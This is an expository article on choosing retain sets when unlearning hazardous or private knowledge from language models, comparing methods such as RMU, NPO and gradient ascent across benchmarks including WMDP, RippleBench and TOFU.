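# Choosing what must stay unchanged when removing a capability from a model

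## What a retain set does when a capability is removed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or a specific ability, without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it when someone demands the deletion of private data, when a publisher objects to a memorised book, or when a model has learned information that could help someone build a weapon. The developer has to specify both what the model should lose and what should stay unchanged.

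It is hard to remove hazardous biology from a model without also removing useful knowledge close to it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and tried to remove the biological and cyber knowledge from two open language models. On the smaller model, Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on college biology hardly changed (65.3% to 64.6%), and the average over MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But accuracy on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the model also lost textbook knowledge that much of ordinary medicine depends on.

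Newer models show the same problem. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, applied two removal methods to Qwen2.5-14B and tested it, without answer options, on virology questions that neither method was meant to affect. The original model answered 34.3% correctly, compared with 24.7% after RMU and 5.4% after NPO (both explained below). These scores aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because NPO also removed more of the hazardous material. The model still answered 2.5% of the hazardous questions correctly after NPO and 8.4% after RMU.

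The *forget set* contains examples that represent what should be removed. For the biology case, Li and colleagues used the PubMed papers behind their questions. The *retain set* contains examples used to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour during removal. *Held-out neighbours* are items close to the forget set that are kept out of training and used to test for damage, as the introductory virology questions were. *Collateral damage* is any loss of performance on things the developer did not mean to remove.

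Li and colleagues compiled a retain set of general biology papers but did not use it. Their method worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text, because similar text retaught the model some of what had been removed. They instead used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and acknowledged that this kind of retain set did not let the method precisely locate the boundary between what to remove and what to keep. The items that most need protection may therefore also be the ones that most interfere with the removal.

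### The training objective

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss rewards the model for doing worse on the forget set, the retain loss penalises change on the retain set, and the weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Li and colleagues chose $\alpha = 5000$ for Zephyr-7B and $\alpha = 7$ for the larger Yi-34B, so $\alpha$ alone is a poor guide to how much protection a model gets. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that the best value varied so much between models and datasets that they adjusted it automatically during training.

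This formula has no term for an item in neither set. Training can still affect such an item, because the same parameters serve many items. Raising $\alpha$ makes training preserve behavior on the retain set more strongly, but it helps an outside item only to the extent that the item relies on the same parameters as something in the retain set.

Two retain losses are common. The first is the ordinary prediction loss, the same quantity that language models minimise in pretraining:

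$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $D_r$ is the retain set and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the correct continuation $y$ of the text $x$. The second uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are identical:

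$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original model. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) and *CALIBURN* (2026) both write it in this order. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on invented authors, puts the original model first, which penalises the new model most where it has dropped something the original considered likely.

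Of the two losses, only the KL loss directly trains the model to keep its original behaviour. It pulls the model towards the original model's predictions, including the mistakes, while the prediction loss pulls it towards correct answers, even ones the original model didn't have.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, so each step raises the prediction loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed with a simple classifier that the updates stay about as large after the model has stopped giving the answer as before. Without a retain loss, the model soon produces gibberish. Gradient difference counters this by also lowering the prediction loss on a retain set, although the benchmark *LUME* (2025) cautions that the protection depends on the size of the retain set and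 may generalise poorly to new examples.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It treats every forget example as a rejected answer and minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

over the forget set. This flattens out once the model gives the answer much less probability than the original did, so the push fades on examples that the model has already forgotten. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

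*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations, the numbers a model computes at its internal layers. At a chosen layer, it pushes the activations for forget text towards a random vector and keeps the activations for retain text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. The retain loss is the squared distance between the two models' activations on retain text. CUT, the method behind Li and colleagues' virology result, was a forerunner with the same structure, but it took its direction from the contrast between prompts describing a novice and prompts describing an expert.

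### Retain data as training material and as a test

Retain data are used in training to preserve the model's other behaviour and in evaluation to check whether that behaviour changed. Using one collection for both hides damage, although it saves the work of writing more good questions.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed knowledge of the 1986 Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used training data from an earlier benchmark, which measures retention on the same questions used for training. They then tested the same models on new questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

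| Model | Retained questions used in training | Held-out neighbours | Other facts about the Challenger shuttle | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 86.0 |
| Gradient difference | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 85.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 84.0 |

NPO improved the score in the first column, but the model lost over a third of its correct answers on neighbouring questions it had not trained on. The general-knowledge score did not reveal this loss. With gradient difference, whose retain term is the prediction loss, the model also learned the answers to the retained questions but got worse on neighbouring ones. RMU appeared to do little damage to the wider neighbours, but it wiped out the other shuttle facts. It also hadn't really removed knowledge of the disaster, since the model still revealed every target fact in response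 to at least one rephrased, reversed or indirect question. The scores move in steps that suggest about 125 held-out neighbours and 25 shuttle questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drops for NPO and gradient difference are far larger.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) analyses a method that assigns random labels to the forget set while continuing to train on correct labels for the retain set. The analysis covers logistic regression with at least as many parameters as training examples. Even with a complete retain set, the method restored correct behaviour only on the retained examples. New inputs still carried an error that depended on how much of the input lay along the directions of the forget examples. Large language models are not logistic regressions, so the result explains how the gap can arise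 but does not guarantee its size.

Removing a capability can cause damage that appears only when a harmless question follows hazardous text. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, found that a model scored 56.4% on MMLU after RMU. When they placed a hazardous-biology or cyber question before each MMLU question, the score on the MMLU part fell to 29.4%. Distraction could explain some of the drop, but their own method, which had nearly the same ordinary score (56.6%), reached 43.0% with the same prefix, so a good part of the drop comes from how RMU removed the capability. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but answered with nonsense when a preface mentioned biosecurity.

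### Damage compared with what

Researchers measure damage against either the original model before removal or a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as matching the retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes this standard exact by requiring that the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models differ by no more than some small $\varepsilon$. It argues that this goal cannot be achieved in general.

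The two baselines agree on any item that the forget set never influenced. But suppose the model learned the usual incubation period of a common virus only from the hazardous papers. The original model gives the right figure, and a model retrained without those papers would not. If an unlearned model gets it wrong, that counts as damage when the baseline is the original model, but as correct behaviour when the baseline is the retrained one. Dolgova and Stich choose retraining because they want to count only the losses that retraining would have avoided.

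If near-copies of a document remain in the training data, a model retrained without that document may behave just as the original did, a result that *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports from earlier work. That should satisfy someone who wanted to remove one record's influence, but not someone who wanted to remove a dangerous skill. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes calling the first aim "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, and the second "unlearning", which removes the whole concept that the examples stand for.

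Removing virology is the second kind. The PubMed papers contain only a sample of the hazardous knowledge, and a model retrained without them could have learned much of it elsewhere. The proper comparison would be a model that never saw any hazardous virology, but nobody has one for a large pretrained system. Benchmarks such as TOFU avoid this problem by first training a model on facts about invented authors, so that training another copy without some of those authors takes little compute. Peleg and colleagues object that this setup doesn't capture how entangled real knowledge is in a deployed model. The original model is therefore the practical baseline for real capabilities. Comparing against it probably overstates the avoidable damage somewhat, because any successful removal would also damage some related abilities.

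### Perplexity, accuracy and log-probability

The most direct measure is the log-probability that a model assigns to a correct answer before and after removal. It is continuous, so it shows a loss of confidence even when the model still chooses the right option.

*Perplexity* applies the same idea to running text. For a passage of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

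A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity can be computed from text alone, without a set of questions, so it is easy to measure over thousands of passages. But a rise in perplexity could mean that the model has lost facts or only that it has become worse at predicting phrasing.

*Accuracy*, the share of questions answered correctly, is the measure closest to what a user would notice. But it is coarse, and it can't show further harm once a model scores no better than guessing. Zephyr's 22.9% on virology is already at that level, because the questions have four options.

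*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) compares perplexity with accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent. On the forget set, perplexity rose to 4.97 times its original value and accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points. The figures were 3.49 times and 3.6 points on held-out text from the same domain, and 2.31 times and 2.9 points on distant domains. Both measures rank the groups in the same order, but relative to the forgetting achieved, the damage outside the forget set looks larger in perplexity. The paper defines a *leakage ratio*, which is the logarithm of the perplexity increase on an evaluated set divided by the logarithm of the increase on the forget set. For same-domain text, the averages above give a ratio of about 0.78, while the accuracy loss is only about 0.39 of the loss on the forget set. A claim that half the damage spreads beyond the forget set is therefore hard to interpret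 unless it names the measure. The comparison covers only one model and one unlearning method.

### Why "everything else" needs a proxy

For a small artificial task, a retain set can contain everything worth keeping. TOFU has 4,000 questions, so after a developer removes 5% of them, the remaining 3,800 are a full list. No such list exists for a pretrained language model. Peleg and colleagues say the scope of what to retain "cannot be enumerated", since it includes every fact that does not belong to the target. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* concludes from this that adding a retain loss cannot by itself prevent wider forgetting. Even the original training data are often unavailable because of storage, privacy or access constraints, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*.

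Actual retain sets are tiny by comparison. The ones that *CURaTE* (2026) lists for four benchmarks contain between 150 and 3,800 items. Even a random sample of that size can miss a subject entirely. If one document in ten thousand deals with ordinary virology, a random sample of 3,800 documents will probably contain none.

Whoever removes a capability therefore has to choose the retain set before knowing what the removal will damage. This requires a *proxy*, a score available before removal that stands in for the risk to each item. According to *SHRED* (2026), retain examples usually come from the forget set's own domain. Wang and colleagues combine related neighbours with general text from WikiText.

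Many proxies rest on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, arranged so that a computer can calculate closeness. The common measure is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their length. The embeddings may come from a separate model made for comparing sentences, as in Su and colleagues' work, or from the internal activations of the model that is losing the capability, as in Dolgova and Stich's. Two items can be similar in one kind of embedding and dissimilar in the other. Cosine similarity is also used to measure damage. *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) compares sentence embeddings of a model's answers before and after removal, and a low value means that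 the meaning of the answers has changed.

A subject's closeness to the one being removed, by any measure, may not predict how much it will be harmed. Li and colleagues chose mathematics as a subject closely related to physics, and jurisprudence as one closely related to law. Removing physics from Zephyr hardly changed its mathematics score, which was already low (34.6% to 33.5%), but removing law cut its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%. The overlap inside the model can also be considerable. Lee and colleagues plotted the internal states of their fine-tuned Qwen model in two dimensions and found 43% of ordinary virology questions inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones.

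Researchers studying hearing and speech recognition faced the same choice between presumed and measured similarity. They could assume from a description of two sounds that listeners would confuse them, or play the sounds and count the mistakes.

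## Choosing retained material by topic

Developers choose most retain sets by presumed similarity to the target. They decide what the target is about, then collect text on a clearly different topic, a related one, or a mixture. This takes little work because titles, categories and links are available before anyone has changed the model. But every such rule relies on an assumption about what else the removal will damage.

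### General text and general questions

WikiText is the usual generic choice when the target is hazardous biology. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) retains it because its content is "presumed unrelated to the forget set". Li and colleagues preferred unrelated text because it won't reteach the model what the forget loss removes. But retaining WikiText protects the model only if the damage is general, such as a loss of fluency that would show up in almost any encyclopedia article. If the damage falls mainly near the target, the retain loss on WikiText can stay low while the model fails on neighbouring subjects. To preserve reasoning, *Reasoning Model Unlearning* adds a separate loss term for worked mathematical solutions rather than relying on WikiText.

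Other developers retain a general benchmark. One option is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) used questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, when removing whole entities from a Llama 2 model. Developers who retain a general benchmark assume that the main risk is to general question answering and widely known facts. That is reasonable when the forget set is also made of questions, because a model trained to fail on questions about one person may start failing on questions of any kind. But retaining trivia does little to directly protect obscure facts close to the target.

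### People of the same profession and linked entities

Work on removing knowledge of a single person has produced more precise rules. For each target, *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) selects as neighbours both the entities that the person's Wikipedia page links to and people with a similar profession. Search suggestions often missed these peers for lesser-known people, so a language model supplied the names. Choosing by profession assumes that a model stores similar people together, so that removing one chemist would weaken its knowledge of others.

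*PRMU* (2026), a benchmark for removing people from models that handle both text and images, combines five relationships in one score:

$$s = N_1 + N_2 - \Delta N_3 - \Delta N_4 + N_5$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are 1 if the two people share an occupation or a nationality, respectively, and 0 otherwise. $\Delta N_3$ and $\Delta N_4$ are the differences in birth year and popularity, and $N_5$ is the cosine similarity between embeddings of their pictures. Every term lies between 0 and 1, and the five highest-scoring people become the neighbours on which the benchmark tests for damage. The equal weights are meant to avoid favouring any relationship, but they make a shared nationality count as much as a shared occupation without any evidence from the model about which matters more.

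Retained material can also be chosen by links between entities, which assumes that removing knowledge of one entity damages knowledge of others that people mention with it. In *Opt-Out*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) chose 20 popular people as targets and gave each ten neighbours. These were the people with the ten most viewed pages among those that both linked to the target's page and were linked from it. After accounting for overlaps, the set contained 144 people and 90,954 retained question-answer pairs, compared with 15,651 pairs to forget. Choi and colleagues expected general text to work poorly for separating a person from closely related information.

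One experiment compared training with general instructions alone to training with general instructions and questions about linked people. Forgetting and general benchmark scores were similar, but retention was much worse without the questions about linked people. However, the test questions were about the same 144 people as the training questions, so the experiment shows only that retaining some facts about a linked person helps protect other facts about that person. It doesn't show whether this also protects facts about linked people who are not in the retain set.

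The benefit was smaller in *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), which replaced its constructed neighbours with generic Wiki data. The average neighbour score fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with the prediction loss on the retain set, and from 0.616 to 0.603 with the KL loss. The forget scores changed by less than 0.006, so unequal forgetting probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

*GONE* (2026) defines a link exactly by storing facts in a knowledge graph. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a second entity, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). After one triple is removed, the benchmark tests other facts within $k$ steps of the head entity. One step from Curie leads to Warsaw, and a second leads to other things connected with Warsaw. This rule can find neighbours that share no profession or vocabulary with the target, but it treats every step as equally long unless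 the relations are weighted.

### Benign text from the same field

Researchers who draw a retain set from the target's own field assume that damage spreads through the whole field. The set's contents depend heavily on where the field's boundary lies, as shown by the sets that Li and colleagues built for the WMDP benchmark in 2024 but did not use. For biology, they sampled general papers from PubMed, leaving out the forget papers and using keywords to exclude papers that touched on the topics of the hazardous questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for terms such as "data structures", "databases" and "web development", while the forget search used terms such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "network sniffing".

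The keyword filter probably excluded much ordinary virology, and none of the retained search terms concerned defensive security. Both sets therefore had little material on the subjects that were harmed most. In a revision of their paper, Li and colleagues replaced CUT with RMU, kept WikiText as the retain set and removed the biology and cyber knowledge from three models. The table gives percent accuracy before and after, on subjects that the removal should not have affected.

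| Model | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores in virology and computer security fell by 16 to 38 points, while scores in the two broader subjects fell by 6 at most. Checking the unused retain texts would not have revealed these losses. Yi-34B's activations on those texts stayed roughly the same size as before removal, even though its virology score had fallen below the 25% expected from guessing.

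The retain set alone didn't determine which subjects lost the most accuracy. SCRUB, an older method that Li and colleagues also ran on Zephyr with WikiText, lowered the model's accuracy by 14.6 points in college biology and 12.1 in virology. With RMU, the losses were 4.9 and 26.5. SCRUB also removed less of the hazardous biology (accuracy fell to 43.8%, against 31.2% for RMU), which may account for some of the difference but can't explain SCRUB's larger loss in college biology.

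With RMU, removing law still lowered the jurisprudence score (by 34.3 points) more than removing physics lowered the mathematics score (by 5.4). Removing economics lowered the econometrics score by 4.4 points.

Later work has combined general text with benign text from the same field as the material being removed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found the original WMDP texts and WikiText difficult to use, especially for biology and with methods other than RMU. It therefore used Gemini Flash, a Google language model, to turn the texts into questions and answers, then retained an equal mix of WikiText and benign questions from the same field. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest benign academic texts as the related half of their retain set for WMDP. A mixture helps protect both general and closely related capabilities, but someone still has to decide which benign texts are related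 enough.

### RippleBench

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how damage changes with topic distance. They started from three definitions. The *knowledge-delta* of a concept $c$ is the model's score on questions about $c$ before removal, minus its score afterwards:

$$\Delta_U(c) = U(\theta_0, c) - U(\theta, c)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta$ is the model after removal and $U$ is the share of questions answered correctly. A *semantic distance* $d(c,c')$ is any non-negative number that expresses how far apart two concepts are. It doesn't have to be the same in both directions. The *ripple curve* gives the average knowledge-delta of all concepts $c'$ at distance $x$ from the removed concept $c$:

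$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\left[\Delta_U(c')\right]$$

A curve that starts high and drops quickly to zero means the removal stayed local, while a flat curve well above zero means the removal harmed everything about equally.

An automatic pipeline produces the questions:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, reads each of the 1,273 hazardous-biology questions in WMDP and names its main topic. This gives 584 seed topics.
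2. A search system that holds an embedding of every English Wikipedia article returns the 1,000 nearest articles for each seed.
3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions from them.
4. The original and altered models answer the questions, and the pipeline averages the differences at each distance.

The resulting dataset has 352,961 distinct questions, with roughly 2,600 to 2,750 at each of 999 ranks. The main results use cosine similarity as the distance. An alternative version uses rank, so the article nearest to a seed is at distance 1, the next at distance 2, and so on.

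Most articles appear in the lists of several seeds, so each question is counted almost eight times on average, at different distances. The tested models had lost all of WMDP's biology at once, so an article at rank 600 for one removed topic may be very close to another, and its loss then counts at both distances. Rinberg and colleagues chose this averaging for simplicity and note that one could keep only the smallest distance. Their choice probably makes the curve flatter than it should be and overstates damage far from the target.

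### How damage changes with distance

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight removal methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using models that another group had released. With every method, accuracy dropped most near the target, and with nearly all of them it recovered farther from it. Earlier evaluations of the same methods on MMLU showed only minimal losses.

The curves differed considerably between methods. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target. Gradient difference and TAR, which is designed to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, caused large losses at every distance. Representation rerouting and PB&J, which both act on activations, left accuracy on distant topics close to the original. The paper also concludes that all eight methods did non-trivial damage far from the target, which is hard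 to reconcile with its description of representation rerouting and PB&J.

The curve also depends on when training stops. Accuracy fell steadily over eight successive checkpoints with RMU, but with ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered. Stopping ELM early could therefore cause more collateral damage than training for longer.

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B to find out whether the curve's shape came from the method or the model. The curves had nearly the same shape, size and rate of recovery as on Llama, and they concluded that the curve comes from the method. The evidence is good for ELM, which they ran on all three additional models. It is weaker for RMU, which they list for only Zephyr of the three, and they did not repeat the other six methods. If the conclusion holds more widely, topic distance can't measure risk on its own, because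 an article at the same distance from the target would be fairly safe under representation rerouting and at considerable risk under gradient difference.

### The gap next to the target

The models scored much lower on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They argue that current methods suppress particular phrasings but leave the underlying concept largely intact, so a low WMDP score can give the false impression that the knowledge is gone.

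Another possible explanation is that WMDP's questions are specialised, while RippleBench's come from the main facts in Wikipedia articles. A model could lose the specialised knowledge and still answer the easier questions. In the human tests, the generated questions didn't get harder or easier with distance, but the tests didn't compare their difficulty with that of the originals. Memorised question wording is unlikely to be the whole cause, because RMU as Li and colleagues designed it trains on research papers and never on the WMDP questions. The gap is smaller when cosine similarity replaces rank, because rank exaggerates small differences between very close articles.

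In choosing a retain set, the drop in performance on the target topic is a poor estimate of the drop on neighbouring topics. Immediate neighbours still have the largest drops of any topics outside the target, but these can be much smaller than the target's.

### Whether people agree with the distances

Rinberg and colleagues collected more than 5,200 answers from 61 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in four experiments. To test the distance ranking, they showed workers a base topic and two neighbours and asked which neighbour was closer. Workers agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one neighbour was among the ten nearest and the other was far away. When both were far away, for example at ranks 100–250 and 500–1,000, agreement fell to chance.

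The ranking is therefore reliable in broad bands but not from one rank to the next. For influenza B virus, the top ten articles include influenza A, and rhinovirus appears between ranks 50 and 100. Herd immunity appears between 250 and 500, and beyond 500 the list includes a European missile-defence project. How far down the list related articles extend also depends on the subject. An article at rank 400 may still be closely related to influenza, because Wikipedia has so many articles on viruses, while one at rank 50 may already be off-topic for the Hadza people of Tanzania. A developer who retained the nearest 100 articles for every target would miss related articles in heavily covered subjects and include many unrelated ones in thinly covered subjects.

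In the other experiments, which checked the questions, workers answered 71–76% correctly when they saw the extracted facts and 46–48% when they didn't, so the facts contain the answers. Workers also matched article excerpts to the right topic in 85–90% of cases and usually identified each question's topic.

### What topic distance misses

A name can have several meanings, and an embedding may mix them. Agent Orange was a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, but the nearest article to it in RippleBench is about the album *Agent Orange*. The next six are about the dye Citrus Red 2, Rainbow Herbicides, a 1975 airport bombing, the word "orange", the blood orange and the colour. Only one of the seven is about the herbicides. A retain set built from this list would protect articles about fruit and colours but do little to protect ordinary knowledge of plant chemistry. Rinberg and colleagues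 report that badly wrong matches were less than 1% of the cases they checked by hand, although that figure describes the surprising results of topic extraction and retrieval, not every ambiguous name.

Items can also be alike in ways other than topic. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that similar wording may matter more than a shared domain or entity link. RippleBench can't separate the effect of wording from that of topic, because articles on the same subject tend to share vocabulary.

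Accuracy is a coarse measure of damage. A model may recognise the right answer among four options even if it could no longer produce that answer unprompted. Its choice can also depend on irrelevant details of the options. When *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", RMU's college biology accuracy dropped by nearly 30%.

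RippleBench's answer key is also skewed, with B or C correct in about 82% of questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the knowledge-delta, since both models answer the same questions, but that holds only if removal leaves the model's preference among the letters unchanged. The skew matters most for the methods that do the most damage, because a broken model with no knowledge left would score 44% if it always chose C and 10% if it always chose A.

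### Retaining one skill while removing another

A skill such as programming has no list of linked people or articles from which to choose neighbours. *Reveal and Release* (2025) removed coding ability using prompts from MBPP, a set of Python problems, and the model's own answers. It retained GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because earlier work had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. The two sets are not obvious neighbours by topic alone, so the choice rests on the assumption that removing one ability damages others that use the same neurons.

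The removal cut the model's success rate to zero on MBPP+, which checks answers with 35 times as many test cases as MBPP. But the experiment measured retention on GSM8K's test problems, so it checked only the skill that training had protected. It didn't measure the effect on other abilities that might rely on the same mechanisms as coding, such as following a long list of instructions.

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) removed Python coding and school mathematics separately, each time testing whether the model kept the other skill and its MMLU performance. Its best method, Key Space Detection, removed either skill with negligible effects on the rest. Pruning, which deletes neurons, could remove mathematics and keep coding. But when the target was coding, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons, probably because the two skills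 share some of them. The cosine similarity between two skills is the same in either order, so it could not have predicted this difference. RippleBench's definition allows distance to depend on direction, but its experiments don't measure removal in both directions.

Removing particular programs is difficult in a different way, because the model must still be able to code. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tested existing methods on copyrighted code and found that the model stopped reproducing it but also became practically unusable for programming. The programs to be removed and those to be kept share a topic and a programming language, and often solve the same kinds of problem. Choosing a retain set for this task therefore requires a finer criterion than topic to separate the code to be removed from ordinary code.

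## Choosing retained material by wording

Questions about unrelated people can be almost identical in wording. "When was J. K. Rowling born?" and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" differ only in the name. A model trained to fail on the first question may learn to fail on any question of that form. A developer who chose questions to retain by topic would probably not include the second when removing the first. Chang and Lee tested whether the failure spreads to similarly worded questions and whether retaining such questions prevents it.

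### Measuring wording with edit distance

*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string of characters into another. Chang and Lee divide it by the length of the longer string to get a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{\text{Lev}(s_1',s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|,|s_2'|)}$$

Here $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the two questions with their names masked. Without masking, the names would dominate the score, since "Nelson Mandela" takes up almost half the characters of the question above. The construction has four steps:

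1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replaces names of people and organisations, dates, titles and awards with {X}.
2. The procedure compares all pairs of forget questions and groups those with a similarity of at least 0.75. It keeps groups of three or more.
3. New entities that appear in none of the other sets fill the gaps in the grouped questions.
4. Only questions that the model answers correctly before removal stay in the set.

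Both birth questions become "When was {X} born?", so their edit distance is 0 and their similarity is 1. "Where was {X} born?" is 19 characters long and two edits away (replace "n" with "r", then add "e"), so its similarity is $1-2/19\approx 0.89$, and it counts as similar even though its answer is a place. "On which river did {X} work as a steamboat pilot?" is 49 characters long and the birth question is 18, so matching them takes at least 31 edits. Their similarity therefore can't exceed 0.37, which is below 0.4, the level at which Chang and Lee call two questions different.

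Chang and Lee call their measure syntactic similarity, but it compares characters and ignores grammar and meaning. "What is {X}'s date of birth?" asks for the same fact as "When was {X} born?", but it is ten characters longer, so the pair can score at most 0.64.

Masking also leaves some of the topic in place. In one of their examples, a question about the poet Ted Hughes becomes "How did {X} rank {X} among British writers since {X}?", which is still about writers.

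### Ten real people and two invented authors

In the main experiment, Chang and Lee removed knowledge of ten well-known people, including actors, singers, politicians and business leaders, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The forget set had 150 questions. They tested the model on 150 questions about people of the same profession, 182 about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from the target's, and 212 similarly worded questions about other people. In a smaller experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, they removed knowledge of two of TOFU's 200 invented authors (40 questions) and tested the model on 34 questions about other authors and 34 similarly worded ones. This experiment had no linked set because invented authors have no Wikipedia links.

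The four removal methods were gradient ascent, NPO, IDK and direct preference optimization (DPO). IDK trains the model to answer questions in the forget set with "I don't know", and DPO trains it to prefer such a refusal to the original answer.

The performance score averages four measures, each between 0 and 1: word overlap with the correct answer, factual agreement with the correct answer, the probability of the correct answer, and similarity in meaning to the model's answer before removal. Chang and Lee adjusted the learning rate and training time until their forgetting score, which rises as performance on the forget set falls, was between 0.65 and 0.75. The original model's forgetting score on the real people was 0.30. The table shows the percentage by which each set's performance score fell, calculated from Chang and Lee's published scores for the real people.

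| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Similarly worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.3 | 42.9 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 42.8 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
| IDK | 72.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

Similarly worded questions lost the most with every method and in seven further runs with other training settings. Questions about linked people and questions about people of the same profession lost about the same amount. Questions that shared both wording and a profession or link with the forget set lost even more. But even the differently worded sets lost over 40% of their score, so wording accounts for only a modest part of the damage.

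The paper reports that similarly worded questions lost more on TOFU too, but its published scores, as labelled, don't show this. With gradient ascent, the similarly worded set lost 35.2% and the set about other authors lost 41.9%. IDK and DPO also hurt the similarly worded set less, and NPO hurt both equally. Swapped column labels would explain the conflict. With the labels as printed, only the experiment on real people supports the conclusion.

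### Companies, products and paraphrases

Chang and Lee also filled the templates with companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. With gradient ascent, questions about other people lost 51%, while questions about the non-human categories lost 79–84%. With IDK, the figures were 77% and 86–91%. This suggests that damage did not depend mainly on closeness to the removed people, because questions about other people would then have lost the most.

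Two entries in these results look like copying errors. Gradient ascent and NPO have identical scores in all four non-human categories. DPO's score on questions about people is 0.721, the same as the forgetting score in its row, but the main experiment gives 0.135 for those questions. If 0.135 is correct, DPO's loss is 82.5% for people and 75% to 84% for the non-human categories, so there is no clear difference between them.

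The larger non-human losses are evidence against a simple rule that the nearest entities are damaged most, but not evidence that wording causes the damage, because all five categories use the same templates. The model also scored lower on the non-human questions before removal (0.575 to 0.655, against 0.770 for people), and weaker knowledge may be easier to destroy.

The paraphrase test is more informative. GPT-4o reworded each question, and Chang and Lee kept those with three paraphrases that the original model could answer. Paraphrases of similarly worded questions still lost more than paraphrases of differently worded ones:

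| Method | Differently worded | Similarly worded |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 49.3 | 55.8 |
| NPO | 48.9 | 57.7 |
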